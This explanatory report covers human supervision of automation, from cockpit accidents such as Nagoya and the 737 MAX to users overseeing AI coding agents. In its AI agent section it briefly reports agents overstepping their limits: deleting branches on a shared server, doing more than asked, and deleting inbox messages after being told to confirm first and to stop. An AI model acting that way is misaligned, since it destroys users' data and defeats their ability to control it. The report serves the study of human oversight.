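Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much a machine shows of its reasoning, plans and uncertainty. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, a handbook for system developers, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) recommend a good deal of transparency, including showing the sources and calculations behind a recommendation and the conditions under which the machine performs badly. They drew these requirements from published research and advise developers to choose among them, because not all suit every system.

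In a 2022 review of 17 experiments, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without increasing workload when people supervised machines or responded to their proposals. The results varied with the task and with how well the extra information fitted into the existing display.

More information can make people worse at catching errors. In an experiment that Julia Wright and colleagues published in 2016, people managed a convoy with route advice from a software agent. They accepted less of its wrong advice when the agent gave reasons, but accepted more of it again when the agent added a detail whose relevance to the choice was unclear.

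Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021, in experiments where 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model calculated its answer were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The extra information seems to have distracted them from what was odd about the apartment. These were members of the public doing a short online task, so the result may not apply to a trained operator who uses the same system every day.

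Checking a machine's output also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

An explanation shows how the machine reached its answer, but to catch an error, the supervisor needs evidence about the world that the machine may have missed or misread. A flight computer could display an accurate explanation of its descent rate and still be using the wrong altitude restriction. Showing the supervisor that restriction next to the one on the chart may help more than showing the whole calculation.

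Operators need different amounts of detail at different times, so a display can present information in layers. Nolan (2023), in advice to engineers who run large software systems, recommends a summary that expands to show all the details, and an explanation for every automated action. She also warns against strongly suggesting the cause of a problem. Her warning fits the experiments on automation bias, in which people followed advice that their own gauges contradicted.

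### A list of requirements

| The display should show | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| What the machine is trying to do, in terms of the operator's task | **Yes.** MD-11 pilots understood the aircraft better with behaviour names. |
| Which data and targets it is using | **Not for the display.** Pilots' poor explanations show only the need. |
| What it will do next, based on the active mode | **Some.** The MD-11 display helped mainly with the next altitude. |
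| Changes it makes by itself, using touch or another sense besides sight | **Yes,** in a simulator, with pilots who were expecting changes. |
| How close it is to its limits | **Yes,** in driving simulators, for limits the car can detect. |
| How much it is compensating, and whether this is increasing | **No.** The case rests on accidents and reasoning. |
| A regular sign that it is working | **No.** United's test showed how long people take to notice a silent human partner. |
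| Alarms graded by likelihood, with few false ones at the highest grade | **Yes,** though the right threshold depends on the harm a miss would do. |
| Reasons for its actions, with details on request | **Mixed.** Reasons often help, but extra detail can hide errors. |

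## How can the machine let its operator change its goals?

A good display can show operators that a machine is heading for the wrong result, but they also need a way to change that result. Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in directability from the beginning, so that people could redirect a machine "fluently" when they saw a need. Almost every automated machine has an off switch, but it seldom lets people redirect the machine fluently.

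### Why an off switch is not enough

Switching a machine off stops it from pursuing the wrong goal, but returns the whole task to the operator. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot just to level off at a different altitude also has to keep the wings level and follow the route.

Automation often hands control back to the operator when something has already gone wrong. An autopilot correcting for ice on one wing may be holding the controls well to one side, and the aircraft may roll as soon as the autopilot disconnects. Rosenkrans describes FAA guidance that calls for an alert before the autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects by itself, a principle known as "bark before bite".

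The machine could also request help with part of the task. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, presents a design concept in which the person and the automation work in parallel at different levels, such as goals and plans. When the automation can no longer do everything itself, it requests the person's input instead of forcing them to take over suddenly.

An off switch may not stop the function that is causing the trouble. An airliner, for example, has several automatic systems, and some keep working after the autopilot disconnects. In two sets of accidents, crews had several ways to override the machine and still failed to change what it was doing.

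### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On the night of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered a lever on the throttles at about 1,000 feet. The lever selected go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines sped up, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path.

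The captain told the first officer to disengage go-around mode and get back down to the path. The first officer pushed the control column forward, but he also engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode. He was now trying to descend while the autopilot was set to climb.

The first officer and the autopilot were moving different parts of the tail. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser, which has about three times the elevators' area, also moves, to "trim" the aircraft so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. As the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3. At first the two movements counteracted each other, which hid how far out of trim the aircraft was.

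The autopilot disconnected at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic stall protection function then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, could not get the nose down, and tried to climb away. The nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The crew had several ways to override the autopilot:

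- **Pushing the column.** In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes, it moved the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the stabiliser, however hard the pilot pushed.
- **The trim switch on the column.** The first officer tried this, but it did not work while the autopilot was on.
- **The trim wheel between the pilots.** Turning it by hand would have disconnected the automatic trim. But the crew did not know the stabiliser had moved, the wheel was outside their forward view in a dark cockpit, and the sound that warns of trim movement was off because the autopilot was on.
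- **Choosing another mode.** This would have ended the go-around, unless they chose land mode, the natural choice for a crew trying to land.

The pilots could also have disconnected the autopilot early. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), found that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override, and that unclear descriptions in the Airbus manual had contributed. The manual did warn that pushing against the autopilot could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The commission also criticised the captain for taking over late.

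A pilot who pushes hard for half a minute probably doesn't want to climb, but in go-around mode the autopilot corrected for the push as it would for a gust. Similar conflicts had occurred on A300s in 1985 and 1989. In 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would make a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had postponed it. After the accident, the Commission recommended that pilots be able to take safe control with a firm push at any height and in any phase of flight.

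### The 737 MAX: a function that kept starting again

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its wings met the air at a steep angle. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle. The FAA (2020) explains that MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. Disconnecting the autopilot therefore did not stop MCAS and could allow it to start.

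False readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 189 and 157 people.

| Override | What it did | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back | Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which trimmed nose-down again five seconds later |
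| Pulling back on the column | Raised the nose with the elevators | It did not stop MCAS, and the elevators could not overcome repeated movements of the stabiliser |
| Cutout switches between the pilots | Disabled MCAS | They also disabled the electric trim, leaving only a wheel to turn by hand |

MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Each movement started from the stabiliser's current position. If a pilot undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three activations. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

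Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes an official finding that, on every Boeing model before the MAX, moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabiliser. Boeing removed this override for MCAS because it intended MCAS to act while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots who relied on the old response therefore could not stop MCAS with it.

The cutout switches worked for the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its last. The FAA concluded that an average crew could deal with the failure without having heard of MCAS, but the Lion Air crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. FlightGlobal reports that the Ethiopian crew used the same switches after MCAS's second activation, and that its third command had no effect. However, the aircraft was already out of trim and flying fast, and the pilots could not manage the heavy forces on the controls.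 Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* points out that the cutout had left them with only the hand-turned wheel to trim the aircraft. They apparently turned the switches back on to regain electric trim. MCAS then moved the stabiliser a fourth time, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The pilots also had little chance to predict what MCAS would do. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, reports that information about MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by retrimming, but the accident crews did not respond as it expected.

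Investigators disagreed about how much the crews contributed to the crashes. Indonesian investigators blamed the design and certification of MCAS, as well as Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The NTSB argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by reducing thrust and using the trim switches more before cutting them off. Even if that is right, the design was still inadequate. The FAA later decided that safety after a stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out a procedure.

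In the new version, MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Boeing promised that pilots would always be able to override its maximum movement with the column. In a less noticed change, if the pilot trims while MCAS is acting, this now changes the position to which MCAS later returns the stabiliser, as well as interrupting the movement.

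### What a directable machine has to do

In both designs, the crew could counter what the machine was doing at that moment, but this did not change the rule or goal behind it. In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues described what they thought such machines lacked, in ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* draws on these challenges in its account of how people and machines should work together. One of the ten is directability, and several others also affect whether an operator can change a machine's goals. The machine must make its targets and next actions obvious, but the MAX had no display showing pilots what MCAS was set to do. It must also respond sensibly to what its operator does, but the A300's autopilot had no rule in go-around mode for treating a long, hard push on the controls as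 a change of plan. The machine must be able to represent its goals and revise them when the situation changes. Finally, it must limit the effort that coordination takes, because a pilot who has to press a trim switch again every few seconds has less attention for finding the cause.

These challenges come from studies of teamwork and accidents, not from an experiment comparing machines that meet them with machines that don't. They can also conflict. The National Academies warn that a more adaptable machine may be less predictable. For example, if an autopilot guessed what its pilots wanted from small movements of the controls, the pilots might not know which movements it would treat as commands.

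A control that is easy to operate is also easy to operate by accident, as happened with the lever at Nagoya. Rosenkrans quotes a 2007 report from a DC-9 captain whose first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. The aircraft rose about 300 feet before they corrected it. A control that changes the goal should therefore require a deliberate action, and the machine should show the result clearly enough for the crew to reverse a mistake.

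US certification rules now contain a general form of these requirements. Under rule 25.1302 in the eCFR, any behaviour of cockpit equipment that matters to operating the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". In Europe, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* uses almost the same words. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives the purpose as reducing errors caused by design and helping crews detect and manage the errors that still occur.

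An override alone doesn't satisfy the phrase "appropriate to the task". The original MCAS had three, but one worked for only five seconds at a time and another disabled the motor the crew needed to correct the trim. The phrase still leaves a lot to judgement because it doesn't specify how much force, time or knowledge a manufacturer may expect of a pilot. The international panel on the MAX urged the FAA to check compliance with this rule thoroughly and to hire more human-factors specialists for this work.

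### Coactive design

Designers need a way to find out which kinds of intervention a task calls for. One method, coactive design, starts from a criticism of the levels of automation described earlier. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that existing approaches to human-machine cooperation all use such levels to judge machines and divide up the work. They wanted designers to look instead at interdependence, how the person and the machine rely on each other during the task.

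Two robots at the same level of automation can differ in ways that matter to the operator. Both may wait for approval before acting, which puts them at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But one might offer only "yes" and "no", while the other shows its planned path and lets the operator drag the path around an obstacle. The second robot is much more directable.

In a 2014 paper, Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure built around an interdependence table. The designer breaks a task into steps and lists the abilities each step needs. For each ability, the designer rates whether a possible performer can do the step reliably, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or can't do it, and then whether a partner's help is essential, would make the work more reliable or faster, or is impossible. Wherever help is useful, the design has to support observability, predictability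 and directability.

A simplified table for a robot picking up a hose might look like this:

| Step | Robot alone | Person's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Unreliable | Makes it more reliable | The robot's view of the scene, and a way to mark the hose in it |
| Choose a grip | Unreliable | Makes it more reliable | A preview of the grip, and a way to adjust it |
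| Move the arm | Reliable | Could prevent a collision | A preview of the movement, and a way to stop or reroute it |
| Close the hand | Reliable | Could confirm the result | A view of the hand, and a way to try again |

The table shows that the person may be useful even in steps the robot can do alone. A designer who only allocated tasks might give "find the hose" to the person and "move the arm" to the robot, with no way for either to help with the other's task. The table also identifies the points where a plan can change, such as after the preview of the grip and before the arm moves.

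Johnson's institute, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, used coactive design in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a restricted data link. The robot had to drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground, and pick up a hose and connect it to a pipe. The institute's team won with 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. The win shows that the method can produce a very good system, but not how much of the result was due to the method rather than the programmers' skill or the quality of their walking software.

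### Ways of redirecting a machine

Designers have several ways to let an operator redirect a machine, and they differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Method | If the operator does nothing | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The machine waits | Whether the action happens |
| Veto during action | The action goes ahead | Whether the action continues |
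| Adjustable limits | The machine works within the existing limits | The range of actions open to it |
| Named plans | The current plan continues | The plan, and as many details as needed |
| Continuous shared control | The machine keeps steering | The path, from moment to moment |

Requiring approval delays the machine's actions, but a time-limited veto lets some go ahead before the operator sees them. Suppose an operator looks at a machine every 30 seconds, and the machine proposes an action at a random moment. If the machine needs approval, it waits 15 seconds on average. If the operator has only 10 seconds to veto, the operator will look in time for just a third of the proposals. Approval seems better when a mistake would be serious and the task can wait. But its value depends on how well the operator checks each proposal, and the students in the automation bias experiment followed about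 65 percent of their aid's wrong advice. Approval prompts in AI agents have the same problem. Neither approval nor a veto necessarily lets the operator propose a better action.

Adjustable limits let the operator decide in advance what the machine may do. On many airliners, for example, pilots can set how steeply the autopilot may bank. A limit keeps working when nobody is watching, but it can become unsuitable when conditions change. Rosenkrans cites a Boeing warning about crews who turned to avoid storms at high altitude with a bank limit they had set for lower altitudes. In thin air, the aircraft may not have enough thrust to keep its speed in a turn as steep as that limit allows. One common technique is to reduce the setting to 10 degrees for cruise.

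In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed using named plans. They compared the idea to a sports team's playbook, in which a captain can call a complicated move with a single word because everyone has practised it. An operator might tell a group of drones to "search the north bank", and the automation would work out the routes. The operator could also make one drone avoid a village without changing the rest of the plan. The operator decides how much to delegate each time.

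Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005, with people supervising up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could call automated plays, send individual robots to chosen points, or do both. When the opponent's tactics were unpredictable, people who could do both were more successful and finished faster than people limited to one method. This supports letting operators intervene at more than one level. However, the game had only a few plays, and a larger playbook would take longer to learn and could itself cause mode confusion.

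In continuous shared control, the person and the machine act on the same control at the same time. A car might apply a gentle force to the steering wheel that the driver can feel, follow or resist. Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested this in 2012 with 42 people who drove round curves in a simulator. Compared with manual driving, shared control reduced the largest sideways error by 11 percent, and drivers made 16 percent fewer steering reversals. Full automation reduced the error by 35 percent but left the driver only to watch. The experiment covered ordinary curves, so it does not show how well drivers would correct the automation when it was wrong.

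Some cars already have a milder version, called cooperative steering. Their Level 2 systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while other Level 2 systems stop steering and may need to be switched on again. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while General Motors' and Tesla's were not.

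The owners watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than other owners to expect to keep driving without holding the wheel when a pickup towing a trailer was riding close to the lane line, and 48 percent less likely when it had been weaving. They were also 26 to 29 percent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane. Most owners in both groups believed their system was cooperative, so beliefs about the design do not easily explain the difference. Mueller suggested that people may avoid steering if they have learned that doing so means repeatedly reactivating the system.

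These results come from survey answers rather than observed driving, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to steering. They still fit the argument that an operator has a reason to put off a small correction if making it means losing all of the machine's help.

### Should a machine ever limit its operator?

All of this assumes that the operator is right, but a pilot may give a command that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Flight-envelope protection is automation that resists or blocks such commands. Airbus and Boeing have designed it differently on their fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

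Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. It also limits the angle at which its wings meet the air. Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but a pilot who uses enough force can bank further. It resists a stall in a similar way.

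The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot react quickly. A crew about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Without these limits, a frightened pilot could easily pull too hard and stall the aircraft.

The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. The China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 reached about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, before the crew recovered. Exceeding the limit can damage an aircraft, but that is better than hitting the sea. The example is not decisive, because an aircraft with envelope protection might never have rolled so far, and the crew may not have needed the full 5 g to recover.

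Either kind of protection can fail when its data is wrong. In 2008 false sensor readings caused the computers on a Qantas A330 to push the nose down suddenly in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his stick, which at first seemed to have no effect. Air France 447 instead lost its stall protection when its airspeed readings failed. At Nagoya, the readings were correct, but the protection still made matters worse because it added thrust, which raises the nose of an aircraft that is badly out of trim.

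Accident records have not settled which approach is safer, partly because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways. A hard limit seems easiest to defend when exceeding it would almost always be a mistake, the machine can reliably detect the limit, and the pilot knows it exists. MCAS met neither of the last two conditions. It also shows that the machine's own authority needs a limit. The redesign added one by always leaving the pilot enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

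### From command to confirmation

The airliner descending to 10,000 feet is passing 20,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute when the controller tells the crew to stop at 14,000. The crew has four minutes to change the machine's goal before the plane reaches that altitude.

1. **The pilots agree on the new goal.** One reads the altitude back to the controller, so that the controller can catch a mishearing.
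2. **They enter it.** The pilot flying turns the altitude selector to 14,000. Both pilots compare the number on the panel with the selected altitude on the primary flight display, which shows what the system has received.
3. **They check that the active mode will use it.** Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which some pilots wrongly assumed that the modes for programmed climbs and descents always take their altitude from the flight plan. The crew should see a descent mode that will stop at 14,000, with altitude capture armed.
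4. **They check what else has changed.** In another 2007 incident that Rosenkrans describes, a Boeing 757 crew selected 6,100 feet and a mode that ignored the altitude restrictions in the programmed approach. The aircraft was down to about 9,400 feet at a point it should have crossed no lower than 10,000.
5. **They watch the mode change.** Near 14,000 feet, altitude capture goes from armed to active. FAA guidance suggests that a box or flashing text mark this change for about ten seconds, and one of the pilots calls it out.
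6. **They confirm the result.** The descent slows, the altimeter settles at 14,000, and the display shows that the autopilot is holding that altitude.

If the crew makes a mistake at any of the first four steps, they have time to correct it before the aircraft reaches 14,000 feet. If they wait for the altimeter to show the mistake, they will find out only when the aircraft passes through the altitude where it should have stopped, with other traffic crossing below.

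## Do the same problems arise with AI agents?

Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program is an operator, like the crew that dialled in 14,000 feet. They set the goal and have to notice if the agent pursues it the wrong way. Research from 2026 suggests that people miss agents' failures much as they miss those of other machines. But an agent's user often has time to check the work before anything depends on it, which makes other remedies possible.

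### What carries over and what differs

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and change files, run commands and use the results to choose their next action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, which is similar to how pilots and automation divide work in a cockpit. Each instruction led to about ten actions.

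AI agents' goals are far more open-ended. An altitude selector accepts a number, whereas an agent receives a sentence and has to infer what it covers. In one incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Limiting where an agent can act doesn't fully solve this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked.

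An agent also has no fixed set of modes. An analyst can list an autopilot's states and test whether the display distinguishes the ones that matter, but an agent puts together new steps for each task. Some products have a few broad modes, such as planning and acting, but an agent doesn't always keep to them. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, describe an early spreadsheet agent that sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They replaced it with two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools.

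Mistakes in code can be harder to spot than a wrong altitude on a dial, because wrong code can look just like correct code. But a programmer can usually read a change, test it and discard it before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Those few can still do harm quickly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

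Many users also divide their attention among several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 percent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the complacency experiments, competing tasks made people poor monitors.

### Checking code that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew basic Python each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the code passed the check but had a hidden defect.

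Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but the instructions included a warning that it covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

One hidden-defect task produced no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71 (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

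Few of them had accepted the code without looking at it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
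| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a well-aimed test | 26 |
| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it. To think of the refund test, a person needs an idea of what could go wrong that doesn't come from the agent. Many people asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, without considering what those tests left out.

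Knowledge of programming helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Similarly, in Anthropic's data on sessions that ran into trouble, people the classifier rated as experts in the subject reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learned to run the plant by hand therefore seems to apply to people who use agents for work they could not do themselves.

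After three tasks, participants received feedback on how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Ordinary users rarely get such prompt feedback, and some participants had begun to suspect a trap.

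The experiment also provides suggestive evidence that a single success was enough to make people relax after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, however. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, which matters because participants fixed the easiest hidden defect 75 percent of the time and the hardest 8 percent. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for the task mix, but with so few tasks any adjustment is rough.

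Overall, people did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure (40 percent) than before one (39 percent). The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 40 percent of 35 tasks is 14 fixed defects, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's success rate doubles.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it protects users only if they read the request. When people stop paying close attention to what they approve, it is called approval fatigue.

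Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, this rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they are willing to refuse, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

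An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers with their own files at risk. But the conditions were otherwise typical of using an agent, with one bad request among dozens of good ones.

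Some people hardly read the approval requests. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read them carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to stop the requests. Reading a request may not help much if it is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the approval process had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script named "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

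*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, as well as from trust. A designer who treats each approval as a sign of trust may therefore be mistaken.

### When people interrupt

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they change how they supervise it. Anthropic's February 2026 figures compare newer and more experienced users:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
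|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in users' strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But an agent that acts without asking also has more chances to go wrong, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean better supervision. The figures don't show how often an agent made a mistake and nobody interrupted it.

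Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 percent when the user changed the requirements partway through. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35 percent of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. An autopilot seldom gives its crew this kind of help, but the help is useful only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

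### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents raise the same problems and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to approve an agent's actions, follow a long, fast stream of text, and judge the results, all while pursuing a task of their own. The interface gives them little help, so they fall back on shortcuts. They also do less of the underlying work, and so lose the knowledge and critical habits they need to supervise the agent.

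The evidence for parts of this is fairly good. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite studies of overreliance on chatbots, research linking automation to lost skills, and an early study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. However, much of this research concerns other kinds of systems. It is an inference that people get worse at supervising agents after months of doing it, and testing it would require a study that assessed the same people before and after.

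Mitchell and colleagues' boldest claim is that there is a "potential" feedback loop. A tired supervisor is likely to approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, later models will produce more work of that kind, which is even easier to approve without thinking. Two parts of the loop have support, since developers do train models on human feedback and users tend to prefer models that agree with them. But nobody has shown the whole loop operating in agents.

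The two experiments above give this argument mixed support. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, but that may have been due to fatigue rather than a loss of skill. Dissanayake's participants got better over a session in which they learned what they had missed.

One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions, whereas search engines return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake's second round suggests that people can adapt if someone shows them their mistakes, though that is a demanding condition.

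Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that people seldom study explanations closely, and that no display can make up for a six-hour session or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. A further objection is that well-aligned AI will need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could make things worse. The point about training depends on the unproven loop, but the lack of a demonstrated system is enough to justify supervision now, and laws such as the EU AI Act require it for high-risk systems anyway.

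Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that they assembled from other research and did not test together on agents. These include having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and rotating people between tasks. Workers would also regularly do the job without AI, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

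### Editing, pausing and rewinding

Users might supervise an agent better if they could redirect it more easily. Kumar and colleagues tested this at Microsoft with 24 spreadsheet users. Each did one task with an ordinary agent and another with a version that first asked questions and wrote a plan of up to seven steps. Users could edit or reorder the steps, add new ones, or run only the first few and look at the result.

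Only two people edited the plan on the screen, six ran part of a plan, and ten changed the first plan in any way, including by typing a message. The agent's questions had more effect, and participants answered 88 of the 99. With planning, 14 percent of their requirements came up after the agent had changed the spreadsheet, compared with 41 percent without planning. They also made fewer rounds of corrections (1.4 on average instead of 2.2), but took slightly longer overall, and the finished spreadsheets were much the same. Most people preferred the planning version, and 14 praised the ability to edit a plan, though most of them had not used it.

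An agent's plan describes what it will do, but not what it must leave unchanged. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lists the result the user wants, the facts that must not change and what the applications currently show. For example, a user moving a meeting could change its date and mark a flight booking as protected. The user can also pause the agent or roll it back to an earlier point, and the interface marks actions that can't be undone. A separate model checks the screen before the system treats the task as complete.

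Thirty-seven people used this interface and an ordinary chat window to supervise recorded agent runs. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.6 with the new interface and 4.6 with chat, and their trust at 5.5 and 4.4. Eleven people rolled the agent back with the new interface, 17 times in all, while two people did so with chat, four times in all. But their interventions succeeded in 18 of 35 scored attempts with either interface.

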